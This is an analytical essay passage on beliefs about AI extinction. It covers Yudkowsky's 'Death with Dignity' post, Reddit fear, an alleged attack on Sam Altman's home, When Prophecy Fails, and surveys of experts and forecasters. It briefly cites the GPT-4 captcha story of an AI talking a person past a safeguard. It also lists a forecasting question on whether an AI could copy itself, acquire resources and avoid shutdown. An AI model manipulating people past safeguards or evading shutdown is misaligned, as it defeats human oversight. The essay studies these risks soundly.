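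### LessWrong and "Death with Dignity"

LessWrong is a good place to look for these effects. Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 to teach clearer thinking, partly because he hoped clearer thinkers would take the danger from AI seriously, so its members were never a random sample of the public. In the forum's 2016 survey, their average age was 28 and men outnumbered women by about five to one.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem or survive, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, only its title and one answer in it were jokes.

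He measured dignity by the odds of survival, meaning the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Dignity gained, in bits = log₂(odds of survival afterwards ÷ odds of survival before)

On Yudkowsky's log-odds score, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, because it roughly doubles the odds. Raising it from 50% to 67% also earns about one bit, though the gain is about 170 times as large in percentage points. Someone who thinks the position is almost hopeless can therefore still see progress. The score doesn't change which of two plans is better if their effects are known, because the plan that raises the odds more also raises the probability more. Yudkowsky was offering a way to stay motivated rather than an argument for fatalism.

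Readers disagreed about whether the "death with dignity" slogan would work. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic post, presents it as a remedy for giving up. According to the post, people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed or spend their tech salaries on short-term pleasures.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that doom was very likely and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but called Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". Its alternative came from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. The player should assume that the card will come and play accordingly. Yudkowsky had warned against something close to this, because people who allow themselves one lucky assumption tend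 to add another. A plan that needs two independent strokes of luck, each with a 10% chance, will work only 1% of the time.

In June 2022 Paul Christiano published a long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and complained that Yudkowsky's confident claims went far beyond what his arguments supported. The post became one of the most upvoted in the forum's history, which is good evidence that members don't simply defer to the founder and that they reward things other than pessimism.

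But Christiano himself put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so the argument that LessWrong's members applauded was between someone who found the situation alarming and someone who found it nearly hopeless. People who put the chance at 0.1% have little reason to spend time discussing it. LessWrong's members may therefore be much better at resisting deference than at correcting for the forum's tendency to attract people who are already worried.

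Several of LessWrong's habits work against conformity. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so they can reward a strong argument for a conclusion they reject. Members press one another to give probabilities and to say what would change their minds. Each year they vote again on older posts, after the excitement has passed. Some members distinguish between what they would conclude on their own and what they believe after considering other people's opinions. If everyone reported the first, readers could combine the estimates without counting Yudkowsky's opinion again through people who defer to him.

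Other features work in the opposite direction. Votes by members with high standing carry more weight, which can help established opinions persist. Yudkowsky also banned one topic after a member argued in 2010 that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to build it, an idea now famous as Roko's basilisk. He said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

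To measure each effect, a researcher would need to ask the same members for their estimates every year, and keep asking those who left. A rise among people who stayed would suggest that reading and discussion had changed their minds. If the average rose while individual estimates stayed the same, the cause would be selection.

### Fear on Reddit

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyses a much larger collection of 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025, but all of them come from two Reddit communities. r/AIDangers is for discussing the risks of AI in general, and r/ChatbotAddiction is for people who struggle to stop using chatbots. The sample doesn't include LessWrong.

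Extinction is only a small part of what these people discussed. The researchers used language models to help sort the posts into 14 themes. One theme, which covers existential danger, alignment and AI systems that act on their own, accounts for 146 posts, or 12%. Posts about addiction, recovery, coping and harm to mental health make up 39%. These percentages are puzzling, because the counts in the table add up to only 1,185 posts, less than half of the 2,428 in the sample. The 146 posts would be 6% of the full sample.

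The study does contain evidence of distress. Fear was higher on average in posts about losing control and about technical risks than in the other groups. One user described being "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI, and panicked about dying young. Zhu and colleagues conclude that exposure to speculation about AI risk is enough to cause panic and hopelessness in some people. Posts like this can't establish that, because the user may already have been very anxious. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they can't tell whether AI causes distress or amplifies existing problems.

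The researchers also argue that discussion in these communities amplifies the sense of danger. They cite posts that list one feared consequence after another, from fake videos to mass unemployment. One user offered the story of GPT-4 and the captcha as proof that AI can talk people into bypassing safeguards. These posts might reflect amplification, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after taking part, so the posts could also have come from people who already had these fears.

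### Does expecting doom make people act?

The quarrel over "Death with Dignity" was partly about whether people who expect the worst try harder or give up. The most useful large experiment on this question concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One described the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It did the most to make people willing to share climate information on social media, raising sharing by about 12%.

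The researchers also offered participants a task that took more effort. They could work through pages of numbers, picking out those that fitted a rule, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. People who had received the gloomy message did less of this work than the comparison group.

So the message encouraged a one-click action but discouraged tree planting, which takes patience. Gloom may not fully explain the drop in tree planting, because none of the 11 interventions increased it and several reduced it. People who have just worked through any intervention may be less willing to start a dull task.

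The result applies only partly to AI. The participants saw one message for a few minutes, whereas members of a forum may think about doom for years. Picking out numbers is also very different from changing careers or lobbying a politician. And the experiment varied what people read, not whether they expected humanity to die. It gives good reason to doubt that 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's post will lead to much work on AI safety, but it doesn't show that committed pessimists are idle.

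Fear seems more likely to lead to action when people think action will help. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of about 100 studies of frightening health messages. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people they could do something effective. Otherwise, people tended to react defensively, for example by avoiding the subject. If the same is true of AI, a writer who describes extinction without mentioning a remedy may produce the resignation that Yudkowsky's readers were worried about.

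Some people become miserable. One reader of "Death with Dignity" wrote that it had brought them to tears, and suggested that the forum needed guidance on mental health. A 2021 survey about climate change by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, covering 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, gives an idea of how common such feelings can become. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and over 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. But climate change was already affecting some of these people directly, so the figures for AI could be very different.

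Pessimism can also lead people to try another approach instead of becoming fatalistic. MIRI's staff gave up on one plan and moved most of their effort to another. By MIRI's own account, the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed by the end of 2020. In its strategy for the following years, MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the race.

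It's hard to know how typical this is. Campaigners are easy to find because they publish newsletters and hold marches. Researchers have very little evidence of people who read the same posts, despair and stop logging in.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A few people may turn to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Prosecutors allege that he threw the Molotov cocktail, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

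Moreno-Gama wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings quoted in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report. Officials say that in one document he threatened Altman and the heads of other AI companies, and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. He had written a post on Substack a couple of months earlier, according to the blog essay *On AI Doom*.

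His known link to an organised group was slight. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, said that he had joined its Discord forum about two years before and had posted about 34 messages. It said that none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous", and that he had no role in the group. PauseAI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from him, but its account is specific enough for investigators to check. Discord banned him after the attack.

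Groups that warn about extinction condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with crimes including attempted arson and the attempted murder of both Altman and a security guard. These carry sentences of 19 years to life. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds two federal charges, possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and that the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation.

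His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes what he did to a mental health crisis and says that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI. She calls the case "a property crime, at best" in KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, calls it a targeted attack. On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The allegations were still unproven at that point, because a judge decides at the preliminary hearing whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

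If the prosecutors are right, the case shows that someone can use the prospect of extinction to justify trying to kill a person, but it doesn't show how often the belief has that effect. If a million Americans were as sure of doom as Moreno-Gama seems to have been, one attacker among them would be a rate of one in a million. To find out whether the belief makes violence more likely, researchers would have to compare that rate with the rate among similar people who don't hold the belief, and one attack is far too few for that.

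The belief could also have determined his target without making him violent. His membership of PauseAI's forum doesn't establish whether the forum strengthened his fears or he joined because he was already afraid.

Yudkowsky had considered this danger in "Death with Dignity", where he asked whether it was unwise to speak so plainly because it might drive foolish people to desperation. He also rejected the idea that a hopeless situation excuses unethical behaviour. Violence makes little sense as a strategy even for someone who accepts MIRI's forecast. An attack on one executive would leave his company and its rivals running, and would make the people who want a worldwide halt look dangerous.

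### When the predicted date passes

Coxon's warning mentioned the end of the decade. If that date passes safely, some people will expect the believers to become more fervent. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

For their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that aliens had told her a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had shunned publicity then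 went looking for converts.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something they know. People who have lost their jobs over a prophecy find it painful to admit it was false, and they can ease the pain by persuading others to believe it.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently become available. He found that Martin's group had been recruiting long before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had written to more than 50 editors and publishers. The book says apparently none of them printed his announcement, but *Roundhouse* magazine did in September 1954. On 18 December, three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

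The book also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counts this as part of a period with little recruitment. On 18 December, after the saucers first failed to arrive as predicted, she lectured an airman for an hour and a half. The book cites this as an example of how hard the group was now trying to win converts.

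Worse, the researchers helped to cause what they were observing. They and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, one of the researchers, had a special spiritual role, and they called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead gave a passionate speech, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the world being spared.

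The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later gained new followers, who published 24 volumes of her teachings, but Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in any of them.

Other groups don't fit Festinger's theory well either. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, and two studies that found Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after their predictions failed. Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups often survive failed predictions, but Kelly argues that the reviews were biased towards survivors, because collapsed groups are harder to find and study. One review gave five groups as examples of survival, but two of them had fallen apart immediately.

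Kelly's case has limits. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* accepts that there is evidence that the researchers interfered, but sees little evidence for Kelly's charge that they knew their main claims were false. The survival of Jehovah's Witnesses also shows that an organisation can outlive several failed predictions, even if each one hurts it.

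The archival evidence weakens the idea that failed prophecies usually make believers more fervent. Martin's group gave up the failed prediction, but its leaders kept their wider belief in aliens, which no date could disprove. If 2030 passes safely, people who expected AI doom by then may likewise abandon that deadline and go on believing that superintelligence will kill everyone when it arrives. This wouldn't necessarily be irrational, because the argument that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans doesn't depend on a date.

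How much they should change their minds depends on how confident they were. Suppose a woman is equally unsure between two theories. According to one, AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2030, and according to the other it has a 5% chance. If she is alive in 2031:

Probability of the first theory = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

She should be much less confident in the first theory, though she can still think AI is dangerous. Someone who had accepted only the second theory would have learned very little, since he already thought survival was 95% likely. A group that moves the deadline to 2035 and stays just as certain has ignored the evidence.

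If a predicted date passes without disaster and the doubters leave a forum, the average estimate of the risk among those who remain can rise even though nobody has become more worried. An observer who looked only at current members might think the failure had strengthened their faith. Yudkowsky described this effect in a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", although he relied on *When Prophecy Fails* for his main example.

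Some members might say that their warnings had prevented the disaster, as Martin's followers near Chicago said they had prevented the flood by spreading enough light, which nobody could check. With AI the claim could be true, and outsiders could check part of it by finding out whether governments had signed a treaty and companies had stopped training more powerful models.

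## What expert estimates of extinction are worth

The average estimate on a forum depends heavily on who joins and who leaves, so journalists and officials usually look to surveys of experts. They most often quote AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026.

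### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest survey, the median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In 2023, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

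The median doubled, but the average rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when very few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered gave at least 10%. If a couple of dozen of that 51% had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

The answers also vary widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile estimate was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and that some researchers answered 100%. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, their median would be 10% and their average 18.2%, much like the real survey's, but only one of them would believe the headline figure of 10%.

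*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their typical answer was 10%, twice the median that researchers gave in 2023. The models' answers add almost nothing to the human estimates, because the models learn from text that includes reports of surveys like these.

A researcher who sees a 10% risk doesn't necessarily want AI development to slow down. When AI Impacts also asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The events of 2026 may have changed people's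 minds, but a different question or sample could also explain the difference.

### What forecasters say

Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, are much less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament that the institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI and other dangers, gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and argued in teams.

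| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | the same | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
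| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This encourages people to take other views seriously, but participants can predict each other's answers accurately even when those answers are wrong.

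The institute now also repeatedly questions a panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about AI, and tracks their accuracy. In late spring 2026 it asked them about a disaster caused by AI that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article about the institute's work says AI will "probably not" kill us all, but calls the odds worryingly high. But the panel's question was about a smaller disaster, which could leave more than seven billion people alive.

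### What the numbers count

Much of the gap between the AI researchers' 10% and the 3% from the tournament's AI experts could come from differences in the questions they were asked. The AI Impacts question set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher who answers 10% and thinks a third of that risk is extinction is giving extinction about a 3% chance.

AI Impacts doesn't know what the real fraction is. Katja Grace, who led the survey, says in its *FAQ* that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people.

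The wording also produced an odd result in 2023. One version of the question covered any future AI advances, and another covered only humans being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the result suggests that phrases such as "inability to control" can make a disaster easier to imagine.

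None of these questions isolates enslavement, so their results can't be cited as the chance that AI will enslave humanity. The AI Impacts survey would count enslavement as disempowerment, along with other outcomes. The tournament's questions counted deaths, so a future in which AI kept everyone alive as slaves would not count as a catastrophe. The closest question in the AI Impacts survey was about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which around 70% of researchers considered a substantial or extreme concern. That figure measures how worried they are, not how likely they think it is, and it concerns human rulers.

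A "catastrophic" outcome can be much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but that is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a financial loss could reach $100 billion without killing anyone.

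Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or agreed slowdown. If Irving thought a slowdown was likely, he could accept Williams's figure and still expect humanity to survive those three years.

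### Does the subject attract worried people?

AI risk work does seem to attract people who are already worried. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum discussion of a survey of 44 people, reports that the survey's results were roughly the fourth highest of about 15 published estimates, and that people from MIRI gave much higher figures than the others. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats extinction from AI as a priority. The experts may have learned something at those meetings, or people who were already worried may have chosen to attend.

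The problem is worse when the participants are volunteers. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says the organisers found them through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative. Most of those who agreed had something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they can't show what proportion are.

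AI Impacts has a much better method. For its latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. With such a low response rate, it is reasonable to ask whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how an earlier survey framed its questions.

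Grace has a good answer to the first suspicion. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the survey paid respondents. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. If worried campaigners had been responsible for the result, the median should have been lower in this group.

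This check doesn't rule out bias from people who refuse to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two of them had declined partly to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from present problems. There are biases in the other direction too. In 2023 people with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to reply, but gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The latest survey probably also underrepresents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

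Who chooses to attend a talk can skew the audience's average estimate far more than any effect critics have shown in the AI Impacts data. Before Nate Soares spoke at Harvard, his audience's average estimate was already about three times the researchers' average in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who attended and partly to differences between the two surveys.

So the researchers' answers probably aren't the result of frightened people being more likely to reply. The strongest evidence for this is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the whole group. But that also makes it hard to argue that the median reflects specialist knowledge. Someone can be excellent at designing image classifiers and have no more insight into human extinction than a layperson.

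### Percentages and odds

The way people are asked for an estimate can change it enormously. During the tournament project, the institute also surveyed members of the public about human extinction. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

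The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Someone who seriously believed the second would think extinction 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example. It's hard to believe that either group had a settled opinion which the question merely brought out. A box marked "%" invites numbers between 1 and 100, and a list of very rare events invites very small ones. (Because the institute changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, the experiment can't tell us which mattered more.)

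Grace doubts that this explains the AI researchers' answers. A researcher who meant 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how he would arrive at 5%, let alone the 25% or 50% that many others gave. Careful thought also doesn't seem to lower the estimates, since researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who haven't. These arguments are sensible, but they would be more convincing if someone ran the same experiment on AI researchers.

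Experts can give very inconsistent forecasts. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. On a differently worded question, they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be open to automation by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. In 2023, the gap was 69 years.

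The tournament's background material on AI may also have skewed the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates, around 10%, as the extreme and didn't want to sound crazier. If he was right, the medians partly reflect what participants considered a respectable answer.

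### The forecasters' record so far

By 2025 the institute knew the outcome of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
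| Score that AI reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions as a whole, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are right about extinction too. Experts did worse on green technology, for example. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Enthusiasm for their field may make experts too hopeful about its progress, and in AI that happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

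The four AI results are also less independent than they look, because one general mistake about how fast language models would improve could account for all of them. A mistake about speed only partly explains why superforecasters worry so little. When the institute asked them to suppose that human-level or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, a large increase that still left them well below the experts. Most of them evidently doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone even if it were built.

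The institute also checked whether people who did better on short-range questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found almost no relationship. The best forecasters disagreed with one another about as much as the worst did, so their views do not settle the argument.

Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so, where they could learn from their mistakes and look up how often similar things had happened. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. Forecasters could also score well on many of the tournament's short-range questions by expecting the world to carry on as before. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and neither rule could ever predict an extinction.

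Waiting won't help much either. Suppose you are equally unsure whether to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, and humanity is still here in 2100. The superforecasters gave that a 99.62% chance, at least as far as AI is concerned, and the experts gave it 97%:

Probability that the superforecasters were right = 0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

Seventy-odd years of survival would move you by less than one percentage point.

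It isn't obvious whether AI researchers or superforecasters know more about the relevant subject. AI researchers have a better idea of what the machines may be able to do. But whether a machine could defeat every government and kill everyone also depends on war, politics and logistics, which people don't learn much about by training models. Superforecasters might know more about these, though some participants complained about the quality of the discussion, including one who recalled a teammate saying that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world.

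### Why informed people still disagree

The tournament gave participants about four months and a reason to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's mind. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

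The disagreement might have persisted because teams had 59 questions to cover and didn't discuss them in enough depth. One superforecaster thought they would have done better to concentrate on a few points that really divided them. He guessed that about half of the dispute over AI came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

The institute tried something closer to this in a follow-up study published in 2024. It brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

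After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other. They then looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would, on average, close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

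The worried group and the sceptics agreed much more about the distant future. Asked for the chance of extinction, or of a collapse in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. A sceptic who sees almost no chance of extinction this century may still be quite gloomy about where AI eventually leads. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong and how severe the outcome could be.

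In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar diagnosis by analysing the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which AI researchers and executives often talk for hours. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some premises the guest hadn't stated. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

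They then paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones from different speakers, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. For each inconsistent pair, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The second column below shows what we would expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often it came up.

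| What the root disagreement was about | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast advanced AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

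More generally, the optimists tended to see AI as something people design, whose makers can leave out the drives that would make it dangerous. The pessimists tended to see it as something that develops in ways its makers don't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar dispute with MIRI over whether people can keep control of highly capable systems.

Evidence from a podcast has limits. Guests may give reasons in public that differ from the ones that persuaded them, and a language model can misread an argument, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Unsurprisingly, nobody on the programme defended extinction. Disagreements about values may arise later, when people decide how much risk is worth taking for the sake of medicine or wealth. Still, Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a larger role when guests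 discussed friendships with chatbots, so their method can at least detect such disputes.

Research can in principle settle a question about causes, which ought to be encouraging, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that it will be slow. A sceptic and a pessimist can each explain the same experimental result in a way that fits their own view, if their underlying disagreement is about how a machine that doesn't yet exist would behave.

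### Are the numbers worth having?

Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy*, thinks we can learn very little from the numbers. The Irish Times quotes her comparing nine forecasters, who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, with the tournament, where the estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she writes, which suggests to her that they are "not saying much about the world".

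Part of the difference comes from the questions, since AI is more likely to kill most people by 2200 than everyone by 2100. But the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered identical questions, and their answers still ranged from almost nothing to certainty. Véliz is right that we should therefore have no confidence in a single expert's figure. If one informed person says 1% and another says 50%, at least one is badly miscalibrated, and an outsider can't tell which. Grace agrees that with such varied answers, the experts must each be fairly inaccurate on average.

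However, the median of everyone's forecasts in the tournament was far more accurate on the resolved questions than a typical individual's forecast. Taking the median works when people's errors cancel out, but fails when they share a mistake, as they did about the speed of AI progress. Nobody knows which is true of their forecasts about extinction. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer" to the truth, so she evidently doesn't consider all the estimates equally uninformative.

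She also fears that the forecasts do harm, because frightened people may do nothing or hand power to anyone who promises to keep them safe. That is a good reason to publish estimates carefully, but it doesn't affect their accuracy.

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an implicit one. Grace argues that every policy is a bet on some guess about the future, and that it is better to hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, argues that people find it much harder to say where they disagree without a published set of probabilities to start from.

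To see how a number can hide in a decision, suppose a government rejects a $100 billion safety programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose also that it normally pays up to $1 million to save a life. With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme is worth its cost if:

0.1 × P(extinction) × 8.2 billion × $1 million > $100 billion

The two sides are equal when the probability of extinction is about 0.012%. A minister who believes the programme would work but rejects it as not worth the money is acting as though the risk were lower than that, and 0.012% is already only about a thirtieth of the superforecasters' figure. If he has a different reason, such as doubting that the programme would work, he should say so.

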